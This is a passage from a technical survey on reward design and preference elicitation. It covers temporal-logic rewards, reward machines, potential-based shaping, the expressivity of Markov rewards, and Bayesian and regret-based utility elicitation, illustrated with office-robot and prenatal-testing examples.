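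This is a factored reward, a sum of small tables that each depend on a few features of the state. The three tables have nine entries in total, while a list of every combination of the three conditions would have 20. This works only if an untidy laboratory bothers the user equally whether or not they are waiting for coffee. If it doesn't, the designer can use a decision tree, which gives each combination its own reward but repeats the tidiness levels on every branch.

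When a reward is factored, the value of a state doesn't necessarily split up in the same way. The robot can't be in the coffee room and the mailroom at once, so doing one job delays the other, and the value of a state with both jobs waiting depends on which one the robot does first. Boutilier and colleagues therefore warn that a compact description of a problem doesn't by itself guarantee an efficient solution.

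### What a discounted sum assumes

Suppose a history begins with a step t, meaning a state and the action taken there, and continues with a history h. Its discounted sum is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma\,u(h)$$

The first step adds r(t) to the total whatever happens next, so that reward can't affect which continuation is better. The past matters only through the robot's current state.

A user might prefer one coffee a day to two or none, and not care whether it comes in the morning or the afternoon. If the state records only the time of day, no discounted sum of rewards can reproduce this ranking. The afternoon reward would have to be higher without coffee for one morning coffee to beat two coffees, but higher with coffee for one afternoon coffee to beat none. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, since it multiplies both afternoon rewards equally.

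A discounted sum also makes the agent risk-neutral in return, because only the average return counts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the user gets coffee on both Monday and Tuesday or on neither day. Under a second arrangement, the toss decides which of the two days has coffee. If coffee is worth 1, the expected return is ½ + ½γ either way, so the agent is indifferent, but a user who would hate two days in a row without coffee prefers the second arrangement. This is the lottery test for additive utility again, with days as the attributes, because each day has a 50% chance of coffee under both arrangements. A designer can build risk aversion about one day's result into that day's reward, but not risk aversion about the total.

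In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a case in which such caution requires memory. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Suppose its objective is the average return minus three times the variance. If it always takes the 1, its return is 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it received first, its return is always 1, which scores 1. The best choice depends on the first result, so a policy that depends only on the current state can't make it unless the state includes that result.

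Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A user might want the laboratory tidy as soon as possible after nine o'clock, or not want mail to sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes, and neither wish can be expressed as a sum of rewards over the states of the office example. But they point out that separability depends on how the states are represented. If the state also includes a clock and the time the mail has been waiting, a sum works again, though the model then needs more states and clumsier descriptions of the actions. For the user who wants one coffee a day, it's enough to add a yes-or-no variable for whether they had coffee that morning.

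### Rewards for patterns of behaviour

Finding a good set of extra variables by hand can take a lot of ingenuity. Boutilier and Puterman had suggested ways to do it for simple requests, and a year later Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated the work in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). The designer writes down the behaviour to reward, and an algorithm works out what the agent has to remember.

The designer uses a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its formulas concern only the present and the past, since a reward should depend on what has already happened. "Previously p" is true if p held one step ago. "Once p" is true if p has held at any step up to now. "p since q" is true if q held at some step and p has held at every step after it. The designer assigns a number to each formula, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers attached to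 the formulas that are true.

This language can express several versions of a simple goal. "The laboratory is tidy" gives a reward at every step on which the laboratory is tidy, so the robot has a reason to keep it that way. "Tidy, and not previously once tidy" gives a reward only at the first step on which it is tidy. "Once tidy" gives a reward at every step from that first one onwards, even if the laboratory becomes untidy again.

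Now suppose the designer wants to reward only the first coffee after a request. Let C mean that the user asks for coffee and G that the robot delivers it. "G and once C" is too generous, because after a single request it pays for every coffee for ever. The right formula is

$$G \;\wedge\; \text{previously}\,(\neg G \ \text{since}\ C)$$

In words, the robot delivers coffee now, and as of the previous step there had been a request with no delivery after it.

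To find out what the agent must remember, the algorithm works backwards, asking what had to be true one step earlier for a formula to be true now. Bacchus and colleagues call this regression. Write F for "¬G since C", which means that a request is outstanding. The reward is due if G is true now and F was true one step ago. F itself is true now if C is true now, or if G is false now and F was true one step ago. Going back another step only brings up F again, so the agent needs to remember a single yes-or-no fact. The algorithm makes up to two copies of each state, one for each answer, and attaches the reward r to the copies in which a request was outstanding and the robot now delivers coffee:

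| Step | Event | Request outstanding one step ago? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 0 |
| 1 | Request | No | 0 |
| 2 | None | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Coffee | Yes | r |
| 4 | Coffee | No | 0 |
| 5 | Request | No | 0 |
| 6 | Coffee | Yes | r |

The 1999 office robot has a variable of this kind built in by hand, which becomes true when the user asks for coffee and false when the robot delivers it.

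Bacchus and colleagues prove that the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP equivalent to the original. Each policy for it corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original problem with the same value. A standard planning program can therefore solve the enlarged problem, and the agent follows the solution by updating its extra variables as it acts.

The method also handles deadlines. With rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for delivering coffee within one, two and three steps of a request, a delivery after one step earns all three rewards, a delivery after two steps earns r₂ + r₃, and a delivery after three steps earns only r₃.

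Tracking the history that these rewards depend on makes the state space larger. For example, a reward for Q now if P held two steps ago turns a problem with four states into one with twelve. In the worst case, the number of copies of each state doubles with every additional symbol in the formulas. Some of this growth is unavoidable. If a reward depends on whether P held exactly n steps ago, the agent has to remember whether P held at each of the last n steps, and there are 2ⁿ possible histories.

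### Reward machines

In 2018 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, which keeps the same kind of memory in a small diagram. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it as a finite set of internal states, including a starting state, and two rules. One rule determines the next internal state and the other determines the reward, both from the current internal state and the facts that hold now.

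In the coffee example, the machine has two internal states, "no request" and "request outstanding". A request moves it from the first to the second. A delivery while a request is outstanding gives a reward of r and moves it back, unless the user asks for another coffee at the same moment. A delivery with no request outstanding gives no reward.

Reward machines are closely related to the 1996 work. A formula in the logic of Bacchus and colleagues can be turned into a reward machine, and they had already noted that a variant of the standard methods for shrinking finite-state machines would remove unnecessary copies of states. Reward machines add an explicit structure that a designer can draw directly and a learning program can use.

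*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the definition of a reward machine to random rewards. In its example, an agent mines gold or platinum and carries it to a marketplace, where it earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. An ordinary reward machine can represent these payments if they are fixed numbers, but not if they are noisy.

The other weakness is that a formula is either true or false, so the agent may act for a long time before it receives any reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a logic whose formulas have degrees of truth, so the agent receives a steady stream of rewards for partial progress.

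### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding partial progress, which researchers call reward shaping, can backfire. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner training for a marathon who sets the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If only improvements count, the best strategy is to slow down now and then to improve again.

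The same thing can happen to the mail robot. Suppose it is in the mailroom with one letter, the office is two moves away through the hallway, and handing over the letter earns 4 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9 and no cost for moving, delivery is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move towards the office. Delivery is now worth 1 + 0.9 + 3.24 = 5.14. But the robot earns more if it never delivers the letter and instead walks back and forth between the mailroom and the hallway, which earns the bonus on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

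Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the solution in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ to

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 0 in the mailroom, 1 in the hallway, 2 in the office and 0 once the task is over. The move to the hallway now earns a bonus of 0.9, and the move back earns −1. After discounting, the two add up to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so pacing earns nothing. The bonuses on the way to delivery are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, which also add up to 0 after discounting, so delivery is again worth 3.24.

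This works for any bounded potential. In the discounted sum of the bonuses, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. With a bonus of any other form, the optimal policy may change. Because a designer can shift reward between neighbouring steps without changing the best policy, an individual reward has no more fixed meaning than an entry in one of two overlapping utility tables.

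### Which tasks a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for rewards that depend only on the current step. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, they proved that some environments have tasks that no such reward can express.

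Their clearest case has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, because one of the two policies takes it there. An agent that takes the same action in both states is then optimal too, so the reward can't rule it out. The user who wants coffee either in the morning or in the afternoon has this kind of preference. Another example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never turns. If the state is only its position, no reward makes the four straight-line policies better than all others.

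The theorem assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies compared by their value from the starting state. It establishes only that such environments exist. Abel and Ho informally restate it as holding for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others always works.

Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward function. The share with a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

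A program can efficiently check whether some reward expresses a given task. It solves a set of linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The designer must know the environment, though. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

### The conditions for a reward

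Bowling and colleagues ask instead what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to exist. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and require the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms plus one more, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two lotteries A and B over what happens next,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

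where t·A means t followed by A, and ~ means that the person is indifferent. If γ(t) is 1, both sides are coin tosses between A and B. The person must not care which of the two has the extra step t put in front of it.

Taking expected utilities and rearranging gives

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\left[u(A) - u(B)\right]$$

So a step may shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is a discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The user who wants one coffee a day violates the fifth axiom, because having a coffee in the morning reverses their preference about having one in the afternoon.

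The discount in this theorem may vary from step to step. According to Bowling and colleagues, Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that it must vary, because a fixed discount can't represent every preference that seems rational, and he gave three further axioms under which a varying discount can represent them. One of the survey's reasons for discounting also supports a varying discount. If the discount stands for the chance that the robot survives the step, it should be lower on a staircase than on a carpet.

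The theorem also fixes the reward function up to multiplication by a positive number, whereas shaping can change the reward function in other ways and still preserve the best policy for an endless task. The theorem is stricter because the person here also ranks histories that stop early. Shaping changes the utility of an n-step history by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the history stops, so it does not preserve that ranking.

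Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists if it may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. If exactly one coffee has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0, a morning coffee has a reward of 1. An afternoon coffee has a reward of −1 if there was one in the morning and 1 if there wasn't. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a score for a whole sequence into a reward for each step, provided that the state at each step identifies everything that came before it.

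In this sense the hypothesis is true of anyone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it is nearly trivial, because a table with a reward for every possible past is as long as the list of histories that rewards were supposed to replace. The approach is useful when a small amount of memory is enough, as it is for the coffee request. Abel and Ho point to a 2025 paper by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues that extends it to goals about the return itself, such as keeping a total within a given range. The agent in that paper adds a running record of past rewards to its state, which the agent in the variance example also needed.

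## Treating a person's utility as uncertain, 1998–2003

A pregnant woman considering a prenatal test has to weigh early knowledge of the baby's health against a small risk that the test causes a miscarriage. In a 1997 study, Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues used standard gambles, among other methods, to measure the utilities of women facing this choice. According to *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), first presented in 2000, interviews in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour. The problem has 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones, so even the shorter list would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more frequent after the first few questions, as people tire.

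An additive utility function would need fewer answers, but it doesn't fit these preferences because the value of a future pregnancy depends on how the current one ends. A woman will usually want to be able to conceive again after a miscarriage, but may not after having a healthy baby.

Urszula Chajewska and colleagues at Stanford University used earlier patients' answers rather than starting each interview from scratch. They treated a new patient's utility function as a random draw from a population, so other women's preferences were evidence about her own.

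### Sorting patients into groups

Their first method appears in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998. It uses a simplified model with one condition, Down's syndrome, and two tests. Chorionic villus sampling gives an earlier and more accurate result than amniocentesis but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. The model has 22 outcomes and 18 strategies. One strategy is to start with chorionic villus sampling, confirm a positive result by amniocentesis, and end the pregnancy only if both tests are positive.

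Kuppermann's database held 70 utility functions, 55 of them complete. The model gives the probability of each outcome for a mother of a given age, so a program can work out the best strategy for each of the 55 women. Only four of the 18 strategies were best for any of them, and the four were the same at every age. The women's utilities differed in many other ways, but those differences did not affect which strategy was best.

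Chajewska and colleagues therefore grouped the women by the advice that suits them. They measured how much a woman with utility function u would lose if her doctor acted on another function, $u_p$:

$$UL(u,u_p) = EU_u(s^*_u) - EU_u(s^*_{u_p})$$

Here $s^*_u$ is the best strategy for u, and both expected utilities use the woman's own utility function. Suppose Anna's expected utility is 0.95 without a test and 0.93 with one, while Beth's is 0.80 without and 0.90 with. Beth would lose 0.10 by following Anna's best strategy, and Anna would lose 0.02 by following Beth's. The distance between the two women is the average of these losses, 0.06. Comparing their utilities outcome by outcome would give a miscarriage as much weight as a healthy birth, even though a miscarriage is much less likely and so affects expected utility much less.

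The program starts with every woman in a group of her own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Each group's prototype is the member whose best strategy would cause the others the smallest total loss of utility. The program repeats the grouping for each maternal age, because the probability of Down's syndrome rises steeply with age. Chajewska and colleagues decided against a single grouping based on average loss over all ages, because advice that is good on average could be badly wrong for a woman in an unusual situation.

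A new patient answers yes-or-no questions that lead her down a decision tree to one of the groups. Some questions ask which of two outcomes she prefers, and others are bound queries. At each point the tree uses the question that best separates the groups, as measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when all the remaining women belong to one group and highest when they are spread evenly over the groups. The program also avoids thresholds close to the utilities of women in the database, because a question near a patient's point of indifference is hard to answer.

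A teenager had to answer at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five, compared with 22 standard gambles for a full assessment. The most important question for teenagers was how bad it would be to forgo testing and have a child with Down's syndrome, because the condition is so rare among children of teenage mothers that only an extreme answer justifies a test. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more.

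When Chajewska and colleagues tested the trees on women they had left out of the database, the average loss fell as the database grew. It was higher for 45-year-olds than for younger women, probably because small changes in utility more often change the best strategy at that age. More than four groups worked better than four, even though there were only four strategies to recommend. Women with the same best strategy can have very different utility functions, and a few simple questions may not be enough to put them in the same group. The loss rose again when there were too many groups.

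In his Toronto lecture on this method, Boutilier asks how different the utilities of people outside the database could be. This is a serious doubt, since the method learns from 55 women. He also points out that the tree does not account for the effort each question takes and that the program builds it one question at a time. Another weakness is that entropy weights all confusions between groups equally, so a question that separates two groups with nearly equal stakes scores as well as one that prevents a large loss.

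### The value of a question

A second method chooses questions by their effect on the decision. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, start from a probability density P over utility functions. If the program had to stop asking now, it would choose the decision d with the highest expected expected utility, which averages once over outcomes and once over utility functions:

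$$EEU(d,P) = \int EU(d,u)\,P(u)\,du = \sum_i \Pr(x_i \mid d)\;\mathbb{E}_P[u(x_i)]$$

The second form follows because expected utility is linear in the utilities. The program can therefore replace each uncertain utility with its mean and then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Let MEU(P) be the expected expected utility of the best decision under P. A question q with possible answers r changes P to $P_r$, and the expected value of information of the question is

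$$EVOI(q) = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,MEU(P_r) - MEU(P)$$

The robot that chooses between coffee and juice shows how this works. Its coffee errand has expected utility 0.95 and its juice errand has 0.99v, where v is the user's utility for juice. Suppose the robot considers every v between 0.9 and 1 equally likely. The mean is 0.95, so the juice errand is worth 0.9405 and the robot would fetch coffee. Now let it ask whether v is above 0.96. With probability 0.4 the answer is yes, the mean of v rises to 0.98, and juice becomes worth 0.9702. With probability 0.6 the answer is no and the robot fetches coffee as before. The expected result is 0.4 × 0.9702 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.9581, so the question is worth about 0.008. Other thresholds are worth less:

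| Question | Expected value of information |
|---|---|
| Is v above 0.93? | 0.0037 |
| Is v above 0.96? | 0.0081 |
| Is v above 0.98? | 0.0060 |
| Is v above 0.5? | 0 |

The best threshold is the point at which the two errands are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable threshold for an outcome is always one at which two strategies tie. Although a threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the program therefore has to check at most 2K − 1 of them, where K is the number of strategies that are each best for some value of the outcome's utility. K is never larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree for the underlying problem.

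The program then works in a loop. It finds the best strategy under its current density and estimates the patient's expected loss from following it by sampling utility functions from the density. If the expected loss is below a preset limit, it recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question and updates the density. An interviewer using standard gambles stays with one outcome until the patient is indifferent, but this program often moves to a different outcome after a single answer.

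### Learning what people tend to want

Chajewska and Koller learn the density from a database like Kuppermann's. They assume that the population contains several types of people, and that each type has its own generalized additive utility function with its own groups of attributes. Within a type, the table entries vary from person to person according to a normal distribution, and the recorded answers include some random error. The program is given only the answers, so it has to infer the types, the groups and the distributions together. It tries different groupings and compares how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity.

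This is one way to find the groups of attributes, which Braziunas and Boutilier later took as given. It also lets the program use an answer about one outcome to update its estimates for others. Suppose two outcomes that both involve a miscarriage have mean utilities of 0.8 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.8. If the patient values the first at 0.9, the program's estimate for the second rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

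Chajewska and Koller applied the method to the 51 women who had completed the whole interview. The best models had three types, and models did better when the types had different groupings than when they all shared one. But in tests on artificial data with only three attributes, the program needed between 100 and 750 people to recover a grouping with overlapping parts, and the prenatal problem has five attributes. Chajewska and Koller say their database is too small to reveal the true structure. The women had also valued the same outcomes on a visual scale. Because the two ways of asking are known to give very different numbers, Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as separate databases. A prior learned this way therefore describes how a population answers one kind of question, and the choice of question may affect the advice.

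For the experiment with the value of information, Chajewska and colleagues used the simplest possible prior, a normal distribution with no correlation between outcomes, again because of the small database. They estimated it from four-fifths of the 51 women, simulated interviews with the rest, and repeated this for each fifth in turn. The ranges in the table cover different maternal ages:

| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
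|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss for any woman | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The questions were also fairly easy, because the threshold was on average 0.41 away from the woman's true utility in the first question and 0.21 away over 20 questions.

These averages are impressive for a problem with 108 outcomes, but the largest losses are worrying. In the 1998 paper, utility runs from 0 for the woman's own death to 1 for the birth of a healthy baby, so a loss of 0.28 is as bad as moving 28 percentage points of probability from a healthy birth to her own death. The stopping rule limits the expected loss under the program's density, so it offers little protection to a woman whose preferences are rare in the database. Minimax regret, which Boutilier and others developed for elicitation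 in the following years, needs no prior and limits the loss for every utility function that fits the answers.

### Planning several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues value each question as if it were the last, because considering every possible sequence of later questions would take too much computation. In his 2002 paper, Boutilier shows that this approach can fail badly when no single answer is enough to change the decision. He instead treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process.

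The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The program can either ask a question, which carries a penalty and leaves the state unchanged, or make a final decision, which ends the process and earns the decision's expected utility under the user's true utility function. The user's answers, which may be wrong, take the place of the mail robot's sensor readings, and the program uses them to update its belief state, the density P. In assistance games, a later relative of this model, the machine also doesn't know the utility function, but the person is an active player.

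The value V of a belief state is the value of the best action available in it. For a final decision d, that is EEU(d, P). For a question q with cost c(q), it is

$$Q(q,P) = -c(q) + \gamma \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q,P)\,V(P_r)$$

The formula resembles the expected value of information, but with V in place of MEU. The program is no longer assumed to decide immediately after the answer, so a question can have value because of the questions it leads to.

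Boutilier's example has seven outcomes. For the user, two of the first six have utilities between 0.9 and 1, and the other four have utilities between 0 and 0.1. The two favourites are neighbours when outcomes 1 to 6 are arranged in order in a circle, and all six neighbouring pairs are equally likely. Outcome 7 has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8. Within each range, all values are equally likely. The program can choose outcome 7 for certain, or toss a coin between any two neighbours in the circle.

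The safe decision is worth 0.75. Each of the first six outcomes has a one-in-three chance of being a favourite, so its mean utility is 0.95/3 + 2 × 0.05/3 = 0.35, and any coin toss between two of them is worth the same. Suppose the program asks whether the utility of outcome 6 is above 0.9, and the user answers correctly. If the answer is yes, the favourites are either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. A coin toss between 5 and 6 is worth 0.95 in the first case and (0.05 + 0.95)/2 = 0.5 in the second, for an average of 0.725. If the answer is no, four pairs remain and the best coin toss is worth only 0.5.

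| What the program knows | Best coin toss | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 6 is a favourite | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| 6 is not a favourite | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 6 are the favourites | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The safe decision is still best after either answer, so the expected value of information is zero. No other first question does better, because a higher threshold raises the value of the best coin toss towards 0.75 but never above it. A program that looks only one question ahead, and asks only when the expected gain justifies asking, therefore asks nothing and settles for 0.75.

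But two or three error-free answers identify the pair, and the right coin toss is worth 0.95. The program first asks about outcome 6. If that is a favourite (a one-in-three chance), a question about outcome 5 identifies the pair. If it isn't, the program can ask about outcome 4 and then outcome 3. The average is 2⅔ questions, which at Boutilier's cost of 0.02 each subtracts about 0.053. Without discounting, the interview is therefore worth about 0.897, well above the safe 0.75.

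The example is a little unfair to Chajewska and colleagues, whose program stops when the expected loss is small. Here the expected loss of the safe decision is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so their program would continue unless its limit was very loose. But it would have no basis for choosing a question, because every question has zero value.

Errors make each answer less conclusive. In Boutilier's experiments, the user gives the wrong answer 3% of the time. The probability of a yes about outcome 6 is then 0.97/3 + 2 × 0.03/3, or about 0.343. A yes raises the probability that outcome 6 is a favourite from 33% to 94%. All six pairs remain possible, but four are now very unlikely.

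### What the first experiments showed

Solving this model exactly is impractical because the utilities and the thresholds can each take infinitely many values. Boutilier represents a belief as a weighted mixture of boxes, each of which gives every outcome a range of equally likely utilities. The seven-outcome example starts with six boxes, one for each pair. A noisy answer can split a box in two and change the weights of the halves, so one box can become 1,024 after ten answers. The program discards boxes with little weight. Before any interviews, it learns a formula for the value of a question in a single box, using squares and products of the box's limits and the question's threshold. This leaves little to compute during the interview.

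He tested the method on problems of increasing size. To measure accuracy, he compared the value the formula gave a question with the value he got by looking one step ahead and applying the formula there. With four outcomes, six decisions and a penalty of 0.08 per question, the two values differed by about 2.5% on average. The main part of the training took about 3.3 hours, but choosing a question in an interview took a few hundredths of a second. In a larger problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each training step took 0.57 seconds, nearly eight times as long as in the smaller problem.

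The last problem was an auction in which an agent bids for four goods in separate markets. Each bid can be low, medium or high, at prices of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, with a 20%, 40% and 85% chance of winning. There are 81 combinations of bids, and the user can end up with any of 16 sets of goods. The user may value goods in combination, so the agent needs a utility for each set. Suppose two of the goods are worth 0.5 together and nothing separately. High bids on both win the pair 72% of the time and gain about 0.19 on average after payment. If the pair is worth only 0.2, the same bids lose about 0.03 on average and low bids break even.

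These experiments show that the computation is possible, but they provide much less evidence about the quality of the interviews. Boutilier left a systematic count of questions and a comparison with the one-step method to a longer version of the paper. He reports that the program generally asked few questions, but frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. In the seven-outcome problem, it sometimes kept asking about one outcome after it had enough information to decide. He blames the rough formula for the value of a question and expects better approximations to help.

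A shortcut in the method may also have contributed. The program values a question in a mixture of boxes by taking the weighted average of the question's values in the separate boxes. Boutilier's proof that this is exact assumes that the value of a mixture of beliefs is the average of their values. That assumption fails whenever the best decision differs between boxes, because the program has to choose one decision for the whole mixture.

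In the seven-outcome example, each box on its own determines the best coin toss. If errors and discounting are ignored, the shortcut therefore values every first question at 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, including a question about outcome 7, which reveals nothing about the favourites. Even the best question is actually worth only about 0.897. A more accurate formula for single boxes would not correct this. As a safeguard, Boutilier's program asked only questions to which both answers were reasonably likely, but a question about outcome 7 can pass that test.

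### Why the average depends on the scale

All of these methods average over possible utility functions, which is risky because a utility function has no natural unit. Suppose a program considers two utility functions equally likely. The first gives options A and B utilities of 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 0.6.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two functions | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average after doubling the second function | 0.5 | 0.6 |
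| Average after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program picks A in the first row, picks B in the second, and is indifferent in the third. Yet doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the three rows describe the same two possible users with the same probabilities.

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) addresses this problem. He notes that it affects game theory as well as elicitation, because the theory of games in which players are unsure of each other's preferences relies on the same average. He uses the axioms of decision theory to find out when the average leads to sensible decisions.

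Adding a constant to one of the functions doesn't change the ranking of the options, since it raises every option's average equally. Multiplying one of the functions by a constant can change the ranking, because it has the same effect as changing the probabilities. If the second function keeps its original numbers but is twice as likely as the first, A averages 0.33 and B averages 0.40, so B wins, just as it does after the doubling. A prior over utility functions therefore means little until someone has fixed their scales.

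In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) traces a theorem about groups of people to the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then its utility function can be written as a sum of the members' utility functions. The possible users in the program's prior can be treated as the members, which supports adding their utilities together. But each function in the sum must have a suitable scale, and the two conditions don't determine the scales.

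### Putting rival utility functions on one scale

The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction suggests one way to fix the scales. Suppose all the possible utility functions agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and assign them utilities of 1 and 0. Under each function u, a decision d is then as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability EU(d, u) and the worst otherwise. If the program also treats its uncertainty about u as part of the gamble, the decision's overall chance of the best outcome is the average of these probabilities, which is its expected expected utility. Doubling one of the functions is no longer allowed, because it would move the best outcome's utility from 1 to 2.

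This argument still assumes that the step from the worst outcome to the best counts equally under every utility function. Without this assumption, it makes no sense to add up the chances of the best outcome across different utility functions. The user's choices can't confirm the assumption, since they show only how other outcomes compare with those two.

Chajewska and colleagues anchored their scale this way, including the woman's own death among the outcomes because, they wrote, researchers commonly presume that "its value is equally abysmal for everyone". Suppose one woman would accept at most a 1% risk of death to avoid a miscarriage, and another would accept 10%. With a healthy birth at 1 and death at 0, a miscarriage has utility 0.99 for the first woman and 0.90 for the second, so avoiding one counts ten times as much for the second. The second woman may care more about miscarriage or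 fear death less, and her utilities would be the same in either case. The assumption that death is equally bad for everyone already matters in their 1998 method, which averages one woman's loss with another's to decide whether they belong in the same group.

A simpler rule rescales each utility function so that the best available option has utility 1 and the worst has 0. The functions need not share a best and worst outcome, but rescaling discards information about how much is at stake. Suppose utilities are measured on a scale from death (0) to a healthy birth (1), and one possible patient values two treatments at 0.90 and 0.80 while the other values them at 0.50 and 0.90. The second treatment has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70. After rescaling, the first patient's utilities are 1 and 0 and the second's are 0 and 1, so the treatments tie, even though the second patient has four times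 as much to lose.

The rule also makes the decision depend on options that nobody would choose. In the example of A and B, both functions run from 0 to 1 after rescaling and the options tie. Adding an option C can break the tie. Under the first function, C lies as far below B as B lies below A, so the rescaled values of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the second, C lies halfway between A and B, so the values are 0, 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, so B beats A because of C, which comes last. Giving every function the same variance across the options has a similar weakness, since a new option changes the variances too.

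Money is another common unit. In his 2002 paper, Boutilier suggests that readers uneasy about averaging utilities can think of them as expected monetary value. This is natural in the auction, because the agent already subtracts prices from the user's utility for the goods. Elsewhere it requires the user to put a price on each outcome. A wealthy person may name a higher price than a poor one for something they need equally, so if the program doesn't know how wealthy its user is, the average gives more weight to the possibility that the user is wealthy.

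The choice of scale also affects which questions are worth asking. In the original example of A and B, expected utility is 0.5 if the program decides at once. If it first asks which option the user prefers, expected utility is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, a gain of 0.3. After the second function has been doubled, expected utility is 0.6 without the question and 1.1 with it, a gain of 0.5. A program that subtracts 0.4 for each question would therefore ask only in the second case. Once the user has said which option they prefer, the scale no longer affects the decision.

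## Deciding by worst-case regret, 2001–2010

Suppose the robot that chooses between coffee and juice knows that the user's utility for juice is between 0.9 and 1, but has no basis for calling some values more likely than others. Without a prior, it can't average over utility functions, but it can calculate the most utility the user could lose from each errand. If the utility of juice is 1, fetching coffee loses 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04. If it is 0.9, fetching juice loses 0.95 − 0.891 = 0.059. Fetching coffee therefore has the smaller worst-case loss.

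Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed it in the 1950s as a way to decide when the state of the world is unknown. In their 2001 work on UCP-networks, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman applied it to a program that doesn't know its user's utility function.

### Regret and other rules without probabilities

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the feasible set, which contains every utility function consistent with what the person has said so far. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the most that x′ could be better:

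$$R(x,x',\mathcal{U}) = \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\,[u(x') - u(x)]$$

The max regret of x is its pairwise regret against the worst available rival, and minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any option achieves:

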